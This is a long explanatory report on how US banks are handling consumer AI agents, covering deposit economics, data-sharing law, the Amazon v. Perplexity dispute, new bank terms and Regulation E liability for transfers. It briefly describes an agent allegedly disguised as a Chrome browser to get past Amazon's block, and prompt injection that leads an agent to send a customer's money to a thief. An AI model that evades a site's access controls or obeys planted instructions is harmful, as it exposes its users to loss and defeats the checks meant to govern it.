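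The comparison with earnings also depends on whether "earnings" means profit before or after tax. Banks can deduct the interest they pay from their taxable income, so a $47 billion expense would reduce after-tax profit by about $37 billion at the federal rate of 21%, which is still an enormous loss.

There are also reasons to expect a higher figure. The report's range for competing accounts starts above 3%, and at 5% the same balances would cost about $78 billion. A bank that let the deposits leave would have to replace them with other funding, which might be even more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, and a wider gap between market rates and the rates on checking accounts gives customers more reason to move their money.

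In this case, depositors would gain what the banks lost. Apollo's economist was concerned that banks with less cheap money to lend could then affect the wider financial system. Borrowers might face higher rates, for example. That is a serious argument about financial stability, but it differs from the one banks make when they tell customers that an agent is unsafe.

### Which motive the restrictions fit

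Stopping agents from making transfers does not show whether a bank is protecting security or deposits, since either motive would explain it. Citi and JPMorgan still let customers share account data, which is weak evidence that deposits are not their only concern. An agent can use that data to notice an idle balance and recommend a better account, and the customer can then make the transfer by hand.

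The agent may not need the old bank's website. A savings bank can usually pull money from a checking account once the customer has supplied the account and routing numbers and shown that the account is theirs. An agent with permission to operate the new savings account could request the transfer there. Refusing logins therefore slows the movement of deposits but doesn't prevent it, and a bank interested only in keeping deposits would also want to close the data channel.

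Executives have nonetheless mentioned commercial reasons. Schwab's Wurster said, in remarks quoted by Dunya News, that the firm blocked agents because "we want to have control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security concern, but any business would want control over the experience when another company's product threatens to come between it and its customers. Albu reports that US lenders also raised the movement of deposits with regulators. Banks probably have both security and commercial motives, and the balance may depend on how much a bank holds in idle deposits.

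Regulators seem to have sided with the banks for now. Albu, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and that officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had also contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents, and the Fed declined to comment. Private approval is weak evidence of policy, because it commits no agency to anything and regulators might be less content with restrictions that lasted for years.

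Another way for a bank to keep deposits is to compete for them. A partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher suggested loyalty programmes that link a customer's savings to the rate they pay on loans. Banks could also pay more interest, as they did after 1982.

### Section 1033 and the right to share data

A bank can object to an agent even if the customer has let it in, because US law treats access to data separately from access to the bank's computers. The customer's permission counts for more with data than with computers.

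Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give consumers information about their own accounts on request, subject to rules from the CFPB. The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress used "agent" in the legal sense of someone authorised to act for another. A company that runs an AI agent for a customer might qualify, but the word "agent" alone doesn't determine whether it does.

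In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would require banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised, through an interface built for software. Third parties could collect only what they reasonably needed for the service, and customers would have to renew their permission every year. Banks could refuse access on reasonable security grounds and could not let third parties use customers' passwords on the new interface.

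A bank trade group and a Kentucky bank immediately sued over the CFPB's 2024 rule. Under new leadership, the CFPB first asked the court to throw out the rule, then decided to rewrite it. In August 2025 it invited comments on who may act as a consumer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. That October, the federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. While that order stands, customers' data sharing depends largely on contracts between banks and data aggregators, which the banks can renegotiate.

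Even if the 2024 rule had been in full force, it would not have required JPMorgan to let Muse use its website. The rule covered data, including the account details needed to set up a payment, but it gave nobody the right to operate a customer's online banking. The read-only access that Citi permits is close to what the rule provided for. Section 1033 would be little help to a customer who wants an agent to pay bills from inside the account.

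### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading dispute over agents that log in as the customer concerns shopping. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can buy things from a user's Amazon account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorisation. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and got around a technical block.

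Perplexity argued that its agent acts for the user and so has the same permission as the user. Amazon replied that the website's owner must also agree. On 9 March 2026 the judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of the site. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month while Perplexity appealed, and the case was unresolved as of March.

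The customer's permission may not be enough. In an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court considered a company that had used people's Facebook accounts with their consent, and had carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the company had acted without authorisation after receiving the letter. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw the visitor out even though the friend's permission is genuine.

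The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the 1986 law. A bank relying on *Power Ventures* would therefore have a stronger case if it had written to the agent's developer than if it had only changed its customer agreement. Its case would be stronger still if the developer then evaded a technical block.

Amazon's case is about whether a website's owner can take a developer to court. A final victory for Perplexity would make it harder to sue developers, but banks could go on blocking the agents they recognised, because nothing in the 1986 law obliges them to admit anyone. If Amazon won, banks could threaten legal action against companies such as Meta, whose agent runs on Meta's own computers. That threat would be less useful when a customer runs open-source software on a laptop, since there may be no company operating the agent, and few banks would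 want to sue the customer.

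## Rewriting the terms of service

A bank that can't tell who or what operated a session can still settle in advance who is responsible for it. If the customer has agreed to accept responsibility for everything that follows a correct login, the bank only has to show that the login was correct. In the case of the $2,000 that left an account after a roof repair, such a term makes the customer responsible whether they sent the money themselves, asked their daughter to send it or left it to an agent. The customer is responsible even if the agent misread its instructions or obeyed text planted by a thief.

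The term doesn't stop the payment or recover the money. It binds only the bank and the customer, so the agent's developer has no obligations under it, and federal law may override it for consumer accounts.

Banks had terms like this before Muse. Wells Fargo's agreement of 21 May 2026 made customers responsible for the actions of anyone who signed in with their username and password, except where the law provided otherwise. Customers also agreed that only they would use their passwords. In October and November, six large banks went further and explicitly mentioned AI agents, either in new terms or in messages to customers.

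### What Wells Fargo changed

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Customers did not have to sign anything, because Wells Fargo told them the new version would apply if they kept using its online services. Faisal puts the number of digital banking customers at roughly 70 million.

Section 15 of the agreement dealt with fees in May, but in the new version it deals with third-party AI agents. The table compares the two versions, using the bank's summary and Faisal's quotations for November.

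| Subject | 21 May 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count as the customer's | Those of anyone using the customer's password, and of delegates | Also those of any AI agent the customer uses |
| Monitoring | The customer supervises delegates; the bank has no duty to monitor payments sent through accounting software | The customer monitors the agent; the bank does not |
| Ending access | The customer tells the bank that a delegate has lost authority | The customer revokes the agent's authority, keeps evidence and tells the bank |
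| Blocking | The bank may end anyone's online access at any time | The bank may also block certain AI tools or require customers to register them |

Several of the November duties resemble older ones. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news article on the banks' new terms, reports that Wells Fargo makes customers responsible even for transactions they did not want or intend, and counts AI agents among their representatives. The May terms already made customers responsible for unwanted transactions by delegates, in Section 2(d), but defined a representative as a person.

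Section 13 of the May version of Wells Fargo's terms let customers send bill payments through Quicken and similar programs, but put "the entire risk of using the Service properly" on the customer. The bank's guarantee for its ordinary bill-payment service did not cover these payments. The new section 15 applies much the same arrangement to AI agents, including agents the bank has never reviewed, whereas the bank had chosen which accounting programs could connect.

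The definition of an agent includes software that takes autonomous, semi-autonomous or non-autonomous action on someone's behalf, so the bank doesn't have to show that a program chose its own steps. Faisal points out that this could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script. Read literally, the definition might even cover a password manager that fills in the login form, though the bank probably didn't intend that.

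### An agent's instructions as the customer's own

Wells Fargo's summary is milder than the clause it summarises. In it, the bank says it *may* treat requests sent through an AI tool as if they came from the customer. In section 15, as quoted by Faisal, an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". A customer who read only the summary might expect the bank to look at the circumstances first.

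This matters most when someone has misled the agent. Faisal reports that the bank disclaims any review of agents' activities, even when an agent acts on manipulated inputs such as a prompt injection. If planted text in an email led an agent to send the roofer's $2,000 to a thief, the contract would treat the customer as having authorised the payment. One argument for this is that the customer chose the agent.

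*Bankerna* ("The banks"), a Swedish article by Colliander (2026), similarly reports that Wells Fargo has no obligation to check an agent's authority, and that customers are responsible even when the agent goes beyond it.

The law has long held people responsible for what their agents do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent to book a hotel room and must then honour the reservation. If the agent oversteps its instructions, the person may still be bound by what it did under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects a third party who reasonably believed that the agent had permission. A bank might reasonably believe this if the agent entered the correct password. However, a bank that knows agents sometimes misread instructions could find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the customer wanted every payment. Wells Fargo does not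 need to make that argument, because the word "deemed" means the clause applies regardless of what the bank believed.

The clause may also discourage customers from mentioning their agents. A customer who reports a strange transfer and says that an agent has access to the account brings the transfer within section 15, while one who says only that they didn't make the transfer starts an ordinary fraud claim. If customers learn not to mention the agent, the bank will lose some of the best information it could get about what agents do. To rely on section 15, it would then need its own evidence that an agent made the transfer, so it would still have to detect agents.

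### The duty to monitor

The customer must keep the agent within its authority and make sure that its instructions are accurate and complete. This is demanding for someone who uses an agent because it works unattended. The bank says it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities".

Wells Fargo is unlikely to ignore every session an agent operates, even though this, taken literally, would mean that it does. The May agreement allowed the bank to use automated processes to detect breaches of its terms. It also allowed the bank to collect patterns of keystrokes and mouse movements to authenticate customers and prevent fraud, and these patterns can reveal an agent. The bank is probably refusing a duty to catch agents' mistakes so that a customer can't later argue that it should have noticed one.

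Wells Fargo's right to require registration could help both sides, because the bank would know which agents to expect and have a record of when a customer removed one. Faisal does not report that the bank has started requiring registration.

### Sections 17(c) and 20(c)

Wells Fargo's summary lists changes to sections 15, 17(c) and 20(c) but does not describe the last two separately. The privacy terms moved from section 17 in May to section 18 in November, so the sections after the new section 15 seem to have moved down by one. If so, 17(c) is the old 16(c), on security procedures for transfers, and 20(c) is the old 19(c), on indemnification.

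The old 16(c) applied mainly to online transfers from business accounts. Customers agreed to accept any transfer request that the bank had verified by its security procedure, even if they had not authorised it. The procedure is a check of the username and password, plus any extra step the bank requires, and an agent with the customer's credentials may pass the whole procedure. A small business that lets an agent pay its suppliers therefore takes a larger contractual risk than a household does.

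Under the old 19(c), customers agreed to cover the bank's costs, including lawyers' fees, if their use of the service led someone else to make a claim against the bank, with exceptions for cases where the bank was liable. If Wells Fargo has extended this duty to AI agents, an agent's mistake could cost a customer more than the money the agent moved.

### Whether customers must prove revocation

American Banker, which first reported the new terms, highlighted a duty to prove that an agent's access has ended. According to Colliander's account of that report, Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to such proof. The terms do require proof, but proof alone does not end the customer's responsibility.

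Faisal and Colliander both describe two obligations. The customer must revoke the agent's authority in good time and keep evidence of the revocation to show the bank on request. The customer must also tell the bank about the revocation, and remains responsible for the agent's actions until then.

Suppose a customer disconnects an agent on Monday and saves a screenshot, but the agent still sends $2,000 on Tuesday. The customer calls the bank on Wednesday. Under the clause, the customer is responsible for the payment, even if everyone accepts the screenshot as proof that they revoked access on Monday.

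Under the May rules for delegates, a customer had to tell the bank that a delegate had lost authority and give it a reasonable opportunity to act, but didn't have to provide evidence. The bank didn't need proof because it kept the list of delegates and could remove one itself. A spokesperson for Wells Fargo told American Banker that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when this happens. That describes an agent with a shared password fairly well, but it applies less well to an agent that connects with an access token, because the bank issued the token and can cancel it.

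Neither Faisal nor Colliander mentions a definition of acceptable proof. A screenshot of the agent's settings would show that the customer had disconnected the account, but not that the developer had deleted the password. Written confirmation from the developer would be stronger proof. An activity log, such as the audit trail Meta promises Muse's users, might show when the agent last opened the bank's website. A customer who runs open-source software on a laptop may have no company to ask for a confirmation or a log.

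For a shared password, the best evidence is probably a password change, because the bank records the time itself. The change also stops the agent from logging in again.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, described a harder case to American Banker. A customer does everything right and can show that they told the agent to stop, but the agent carries on. This could happen because the agent had already scheduled the payment, or because a fault kept the instruction from reaching it.

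If the customer had told the bank as well as the agent, the reported wording favours the customer from then on, though Wells Fargo might still argue that it needed a reasonable time to act, as it does with delegates. If the customer had told only the agent, the customer bears the loss under the clause. The bank could also argue that an agent with a working password has not lost its access "properly", a word Faisal quotes from the clause.

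### Bans, disclaimers and conditional permission

*Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 22 October 2026) reported that banks were rewriting their terms to ban AI agents. A customer who uses an agent despite a ban breaks the contract and may lose online access. A month later, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a disclaimer instead, which lets customers use an agent but leaves them with the loss if it makes a mistake.

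| Bank | Date in 2026 | Form | Position on outside AI agents | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 27 October | New terms | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an AI in anyway bears all risks and losses | Colliander |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Warning | Customers should not share their login details with AI agents | Colliander; 송 |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | New section H | The customer has authorised everything the agent does, and everything done by anyone who obtains the login details from it | 송 |
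| PNC | 18 November | New terms | The bank is not responsible for agents that customers let in | 송 |
| Citizens | Week of 16 November | Email | Customers are responsible for everything an AI assistant does | 송 |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | New section 15 | Customers may use agents at their own risk; the bank may block them | Wells Fargo; Faisal |

The wording for every bank except Wells Fargo comes from press accounts, some of which relay other reports, so small differences between the rows may be due to the reporters' phrasing.

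JPMorgan's terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details. The bank also warns that a customer who lets in an outside AI takes on the losses, even if the agent does something unintended. This warning leaves the customer liable for agents that JPMorgan fails to recognise, and would be unnecessary if the bank could enforce the ban perfectly. Citi's section H is mainly a disclaimer. As 송 describes it, Citi may block outside agents without notice, and the customer is responsible for whatever the agents do while they have access.

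Bank of America seems to have advised customers without changing its contract. Colliander and 송 both report that it warned customers about sharing login details, and neither describes a new clause. Faisal, relying on industry coverage, adds that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what agents do with their logins.

Wells Fargo comes closer to conditional permission, in which a firm allows agents if customers accept certain limits. The brokerage Robinhood offers a fuller version. A post by XOOMAR on DEV Community, citing American Banker, reports that Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account, lets customers set hard spending limits and gives them a one-tap shutoff. Its customers still assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", but if they put $500 in the separate account and keep $20,000 elsewhere, the agent can reach only the $500. Wells Fargo's clause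 sets no such limit on the customer's risk.

### Citi's clause on stolen credentials

Citi's section H goes further than Wells Fargo's terms in one respect. According to 송, a customer who gives an agent their login details authorises everything the agent does with them. If those details leak to another person or agent, Citi treats that party's actions as authorised too. The customer would therefore be responsible for what a hacker did with a password stolen from the developer's systems.

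Suppose two customers each lose $2,000 to the same thief. One had used the same password at an online shop, and the thief stole it there. The other had given it to an AI agent, and the thief stole it from the agent's developer. Neither customer wanted the transfer or knew the thief, but under section H the second customer's transfer counts as authorised. The news site Startup Fortune says that describing the use of a stolen password as the customer's own instruction is a considerable claim to put in a contract.

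The passages that Faisal quotes from Wells Fargo's section 15 concern instructions that an AI agent submits, so they don't obviously cover a thief who uses a password stolen from an agent. Wells Fargo's general rule about anyone who signs in with the customer's password might cover the thief, but only as far as the law allows. Citi also makes an exception for applicable law.

The rest of section H is close to Wells Fargo's terms. Citi has no duty to check whether an agent's actions match the customer's instructions. It may share sensitive personal information with an agent that the customer has given access, and its privacy policy does not cover what the agent does with that information.

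### The banks' own assistants

Citi's new terms do not apply to AI agents that Citi supplies. 송 reports that customers can use those without the additional liability.

Wells Fargo has taken a different approach, at least for people who share an account. According to its summary of the changes to sections 2(b) and 2(d), customers are responsible for what anyone they let into an account does there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. If the daughter who pays the roofer were a delegate and used the bank's assistant to send the money, her parent would be responsible for the payment. The summary does not cover who would be responsible if the assistant misunderstood her.

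A bank has a good reason to treat its own assistant more leniently than an outside agent, because it can see the conversation. Wells Fargo's May agreement let the bank record and analyse what customers said to its virtual assistant, so it could later check whether a customer had asked for a payment. The bank has no such record for an outside agent. It can also restrict what its own assistant accepts, and the May agreement barred customers from giving the assistant instructions to trade.

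The difference also helps the bank commercially, because it would give customers a reason to choose Citi's assistant over an outside agent, even one that made fewer mistakes.

### Reasons and objections

Citi says it wants customers to understand the risks of sharing credentials, and that it changed its terms to make clear who is responsible when they let an agent in. The change reflects a worry about cost. In January, well before Muse, the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that banks might unwittingly underwrite the risk that AI agents get transactions wrong. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which came out of the trade group's autumn 2025 symposium, includes a chapter on gaps in existing law. The new terms therefore follow at least a year of industry discussion, although Muse may have made them more urgent.

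The banks' strongest argument for making customers responsible for their agents is that the customer chooses the agent, gives it instructions and can switch it off. Being responsible gives customers a reason to do all three with care, and customers who never use agents don't pay for the mistakes of those who do.

The argument is weaker for losses that the customer can't prevent. A customer can write clear instructions and set a spending limit, but can't inspect a developer's servers or notice planted text in an email that only the agent reads. The bank can't either, but it can delay a suspicious payment or ask the customer to confirm it. If the contract moves the whole loss to the customer, the bank has less financial reason to take those steps.

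Duffus's question about an agent that ignores an order to stop is related to this objection, because a customer who took care may still have to pay. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect the use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

At Wells Fargo, those tests may take place out of public view. The May agreement let either side send most disputes about the bank's online services to arbitration and barred customers from bringing class actions, and the bank's summary mentions no change. Small claims court remained open and could usually hear a $2,000 dispute. But neither an arbitrator nor a small claims judge normally sets a rule for other customers, so customers with the same clause and facts could get different rulings.

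## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money

A bank's terms can shift losses to customers only as far as federal law allows. For consumer accounts, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which the CFPB applies through Regulation E. The regulation limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. Whether customers get their money back after an agent's mistake therefore depends mostly on whether the transfer counts as "unauthorised", a word with a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use.

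### What counts as unauthorised

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

Actual authority is permission the customer gave, expressly or by implication. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, illustrates express authority with an order for two concert tickets at up to $400 each. A standing request for the usual groceries gives implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion. An agent told to keep the bills paid may therefore have implied authority to make a payment its user would have refused. The firm noted that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI.

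The "no benefit" condition can also defeat a claim. Lande (2026), in the January Dickinson Bradshaw post *New Reg E Liability*, expects it to be an issue for customers who dispute an agent's purchases. If an agent pays a genuine debt a month early, the customer has less cash but also owes less, which is a benefit.

The definition also has an exception that matters more to people who use agents. A transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. A password fits that description. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a customer who gives access to a family member or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The CFPB could not simply delete this exception because it is in the Act itself, as quoted in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized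 Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*.

The exception ends when the customer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Telling only the person or the agent is not enough.

### The $50, $500 and 60-day limits

If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. The limits below come from eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* and apply when a card or code is lost or stolen.

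| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 of the earlier transfers, plus everything taken after the 60th day and before the report |

To charge the customer more than $50, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from a Federal Reserve specialist, gives an example. A customer learns on Monday that a thief has their debit card but doesn't call the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer can lose $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the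 second. Had the thief taken the $600 first and the $100 second, the customer could lose only $150, because the larger transfer would have happened even if the customer had called in time.

If no card or code was lost or stolen, the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply, and the customer owes nothing for transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement.

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. If the dispute reaches court, the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised.

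The bank also has to investigate promptly once the customer reports a problem. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, it may not wait for the customer to send information before it starts or finishes. A bank can ask for an agent's activity log, for example, but can't put the claim on hold until the log arrives. Customers who report a transfer can still lose access to their money. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told a congressional committee in August that banks had given some customers a temporary refund during a dispute, then frozen the money or the whole account within hours.

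### Accounts and payments outside the rules

Regulation E covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a small business that lets an agent pay its suppliers can rely only on its contract and state law. Individual retirement accounts are generally excluded too, because the regulation treats them as trusts.

Most wires also fall outside the Act. Gygi (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, discusses the CFPB's view that the Act still covers the parts of a wire transaction that do not travel by wire, such as the bank's debit of the customer's account. If courts accept this view, customers will have more protection than if the exclusion applied to the whole transaction. The Act covers payments through person-to-person apps even when the payment network treats them as final.

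Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which also limits liability for unauthorised use to $50. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's guide, points out that a card payment is authorised if the person making it had actual or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. Cardholders can still dispute a purchase of goods on other grounds.

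### One $3,000 transfer in four versions

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent the password to a personal checking account and asks it to pay the household bills. Later, an ordinary electronic transfer that the customer did not want takes $3,000 from the account. The customer gets nothing in return, can't recover the money from the recipient, and calls the bank the next day.

In the first version, the agent mistakes a landscaper's estimate for a bill and pays it, and the landscaper then goes out of business. In the second, the agent makes the same mistake a week after the customer phoned the bank to say that the agent's access was over. In the third, a thief uses prompt injection to make the agent send the money to him. In the fourth, a thief steals the password from the agent's developer and makes the transfer himself.

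| Version | Customer's loss | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions | $3,000 | Fairly settled, though untested with AI agents |
| The customer had told the bank that the agent's access was over | $0 | Settled for a person or company; less so for the customer's own software |
| An outsider misled the agent | $3,000, or at most $50 | Unsettled |
| The password was stolen from the developer | At most $50 | Fairly settled |

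Under the exception, the bank owes no refund because the customer gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it. Goodwin reaches the same conclusion, writing that the law presumes such a transfer is authorised even if the agent did something the customer never intended.

In the second version, the phone call ended the exception before the agent made the transfer. The $50 limit applies only to transfers made before the bank receives notice, so the customer loses nothing. Wells Fargo's new terms also require customers to keep evidence that they revoked the agent's authority, but Regulation E requires only notice. It is still wise to write down the time of the call, in case the bank has no record of it.

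The fourth version is close to an example in the CFPB's FAQs, in which a fraudster hacks a merchant, lender or employer, steals the account details a consumer shared with it, and uses them to send a payment. The CFPB treats that transfer as unauthorised. The wording of the exception supports the same conclusion, because it covers a person to whom the consumer gave access, and the customer did not give the thief access.

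This customer could lose more by waiting to call the bank. Suppose the developer emails its users on Monday to say that thieves have copied their passwords. The customer reads the email but doesn't call the bank, and the thieves take the $3,000 on Friday. Two business days have passed, so the customer can lose $500 if the bank establishes that a call by Wednesday would have stopped the transfer. According to Benton, someone else can give notice on a customer's behalf, so a developer could in principle warn the banks, though a bank may ask for documents showing that the developer acts for the customer.

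The 60-day limit matters if the thief comes back. Suppose the first $3,000 appears on a statement the bank sends on 30 November, and the customer doesn't read it. The 60 days end on 29 January. The thief takes another $2,000 on 5 February, and the customer discovers both transfers and calls the bank the next day. The customer can lose $50 of the first transfer and all of the second, or $2,050 in total.

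### Whether software can be a "person"

The exception applies to a "person" who received access from the customer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither, so a customer in the first version might argue that the exception doesn't apply.

But the definition of an unauthorised transfer uses the same word, requiring that a person other than the consumer initiated the transfer. If the agent isn't a person and nobody else initiated the transfer, it doesn't meet that definition, and the customer still loses $3,000.

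The customer could argue instead that the developer is the person who initiated the transfer. But a developer that runs an agent in its own cloud, as Meta does with Muse, also stores the password the customer gave it. The bank could reply that the customer gave the developer access, so the exception applies again.

An open-source agent on the customer's own laptop is different, because its developer may never have received the password. The most natural reading is that the customer made the transfer using a tool. The Consumer Bankers Association cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a law in most states that treats software in roughly this way for contracts. Under the act, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The act doesn't allocate losses from bank accounts, but a court might find it a useful comparison.

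Treating the agent as a tool could hurt the customer in the second version. The customer has told the bank that the agent's access has ended, but the bank might argue that no other person was involved and that the customer's own software made the payment. Changing the password and shutting down the program would be safer than only calling the bank.

The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether giving an agent access triggers the exception. Goodwin's answer seems more likely to be right for the first version, because the main readings all leave the customer with the loss.

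The bank may still have trouble proving that the exception applies. It will probably have to show that the customer gave an agent access and that this agent made the transfer. A correct password doesn't prove either, so the bank would need evidence from its detection systems, records from the developer or an admission by the customer.

### When an outsider misleads the agent

CFPB guidance protects customers who are tricked into revealing their login details. If a caller pretends to be from the bank and persuades the customer to read out a code, the customer has not legally "furnished" access, and the caller's transfers are unauthorised.

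This guidance doesn't fit the third version of the example very well. The customer willingly gave the agent the password, and nobody deceived them about the agent. The thief deceived the agent but never learned the password.

The customer's best argument is that the thief initiated the transfer and used the agent as an instrument. In an example from the CFPB's FAQs, a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send money. That transfer is unauthorised even though the consumer set up the wallet. The customer could compare an agent obeying a thief's hidden text to a phone under a hacker's control.

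The bank would prefer to compare the agent to a relative. If a customer's daughter has the password and a scammer persuades her to pay a false invoice, she has initiated the transfer, and her parent bears the loss for having given her access. An agent that reads an invoice and decides to pay it is acting much like the daughter did.

The better comparison may depend on the attack. Planting hidden text that instructs the agent to send money is more like hacking a phone, while sending a forged invoice that would also fool a careful person is more like swindling the daughter. If the thief counts as the initiator, the customer loses at most $50, and perhaps nothing because nobody stole the password. If the agent does, the customer probably loses the full $3,000. The Consumer Bankers Association asks what should happen when an agent is compromised but doesn't answer.

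Lande raises a related possibility, that a customer might claim they were fraudulently induced to give an agent their details by a promise that it would never make such a purchase. That claim would work against a fake agent built to collect passwords, but it would be much harder to use against an honest developer whose product made a mistake, since fraud normally requires more than a promise that turned out to be wrong.

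The FAQs are guidance and do not have the force of the regulation. Gygi argues that courts should treat the CFPB's official view of the Act's exemptions as binding, even after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision curtailed deference to agencies, because Congress expressly gave the bureau that power. That argument concerns wires and is weaker for FAQs. The bureau can also withdraw guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in 2025 for reasons unrelated to their merits.

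### Whether the new terms are an unlawful waiver

The Act forbids any agreement from waiving a right it confers. The CFPB adds in its FAQs that attempting to restrict consumers' rights by contract beyond what the law provides is itself a violation.

Regulation E already leaves the loss with the customer when an agent exceeds its instructions, as in the first version, so a clause with the same effect waives no right. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that banks were warning customers they could be responsible for agents' mistakes, and the banks are mostly right about this case. Customers who keep sharing passwords lose their fraud protection by sharing them, with or without the new terms, although Beliūnas wrote that they "may be signing away their fraud protection".

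Citi's clause, which treats transfers made with credentials stolen from an agent as authorised, is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. In the fourth version of the example, the CFPB would limit the customer's loss. If Citi used the clause to refuse a refund, the customer would have a strong argument that the clause was an unlawful waiver.

Wells Fargo's clause, which treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, is a harder case. The bank could argue that customers who accept the terms have given their agents actual authority for everything the agents do. The CFPB accepts that a consumer may give a third party actual authority. Ordinarily, though, an agent's actual authority depends on what the customer has communicated to it, and the agent isn't a party to the bank's contract. If the customer tells the agent to spend no more than $500, the bank's terms don't change that instruction.

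This dispute makes no difference in the first version, because the exception leaves the customer with the loss anyway. It matters more in the third, because if a court decided that the thief had initiated the transfer, a bank that used the clause to refuse a refund would be taking away a customer's right.

Wells Fargo's and Citi's terms both include exceptions for applicable law, so the banks can argue that they never claim more than the law allows. That would help them in court, but a customer who reads that every agent transaction counts as authorised may still never report a theft. Federal law also bars large banks from engaging in unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and a regulator might consider whether the wording misleads people about their rights.

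### What the developer owes

The developer chose how the agent works but usually has no duties under Regulation E. It would have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers only if it counted as a "financial institution". The term includes companies that hold consumers' accounts, and companies that issue an access device and agree with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. A developer whose agent types in the customer's existing password probably doesn't qualify, because it issues no new access device.

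A developer that issued customers its own payment credential, without an agreement with their bank, might be a "service provider" under the regulation. The bank would then have more limited duties to resolve errors. That status may discourage developers from issuing such credentials, even though they could be safer than a shared bank password.

Without Regulation E, the customer would have to rely on other laws. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that customers could sue for negligence or a defective product, but doubted that many would do so over small sums. A lawyer could easily cost more than $3,000, and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Courts in many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The participants did not expect developers' contracts to protect customers much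 either.

A claim of deception may be more promising. If a developer promised that its agent would always ask before making a payment, and knew that it often didn't, a regulator could act without waiting for customers to sue one by one. The association adds that an agent could also be deceptive if it favored another company without disclosing it, for example by choosing merchants that paid its developer.

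In the fourth version, where a thief steals the password from the developer, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank refunds at least $2,950. The bank may therefore have more reason than the customer to pursue the developer, but it has no contract with the developer, so recovering the money could be difficult.

Some officials think developers should bear more of the loss. At the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Adopting this rule would change the result in the first version. It also has practical appeal because the developer can fix a recurring fault for every user at once.

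Private rules could have a similar effect. The major card networks already promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised transactions, and they fund such protections partly through merchant fees. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that banks, merchants and developers could agree on comparable rules for agents. Unlike a bank's terms of service, those rules would bind the developers that joined.

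### Regulators' interest in the banks' policies

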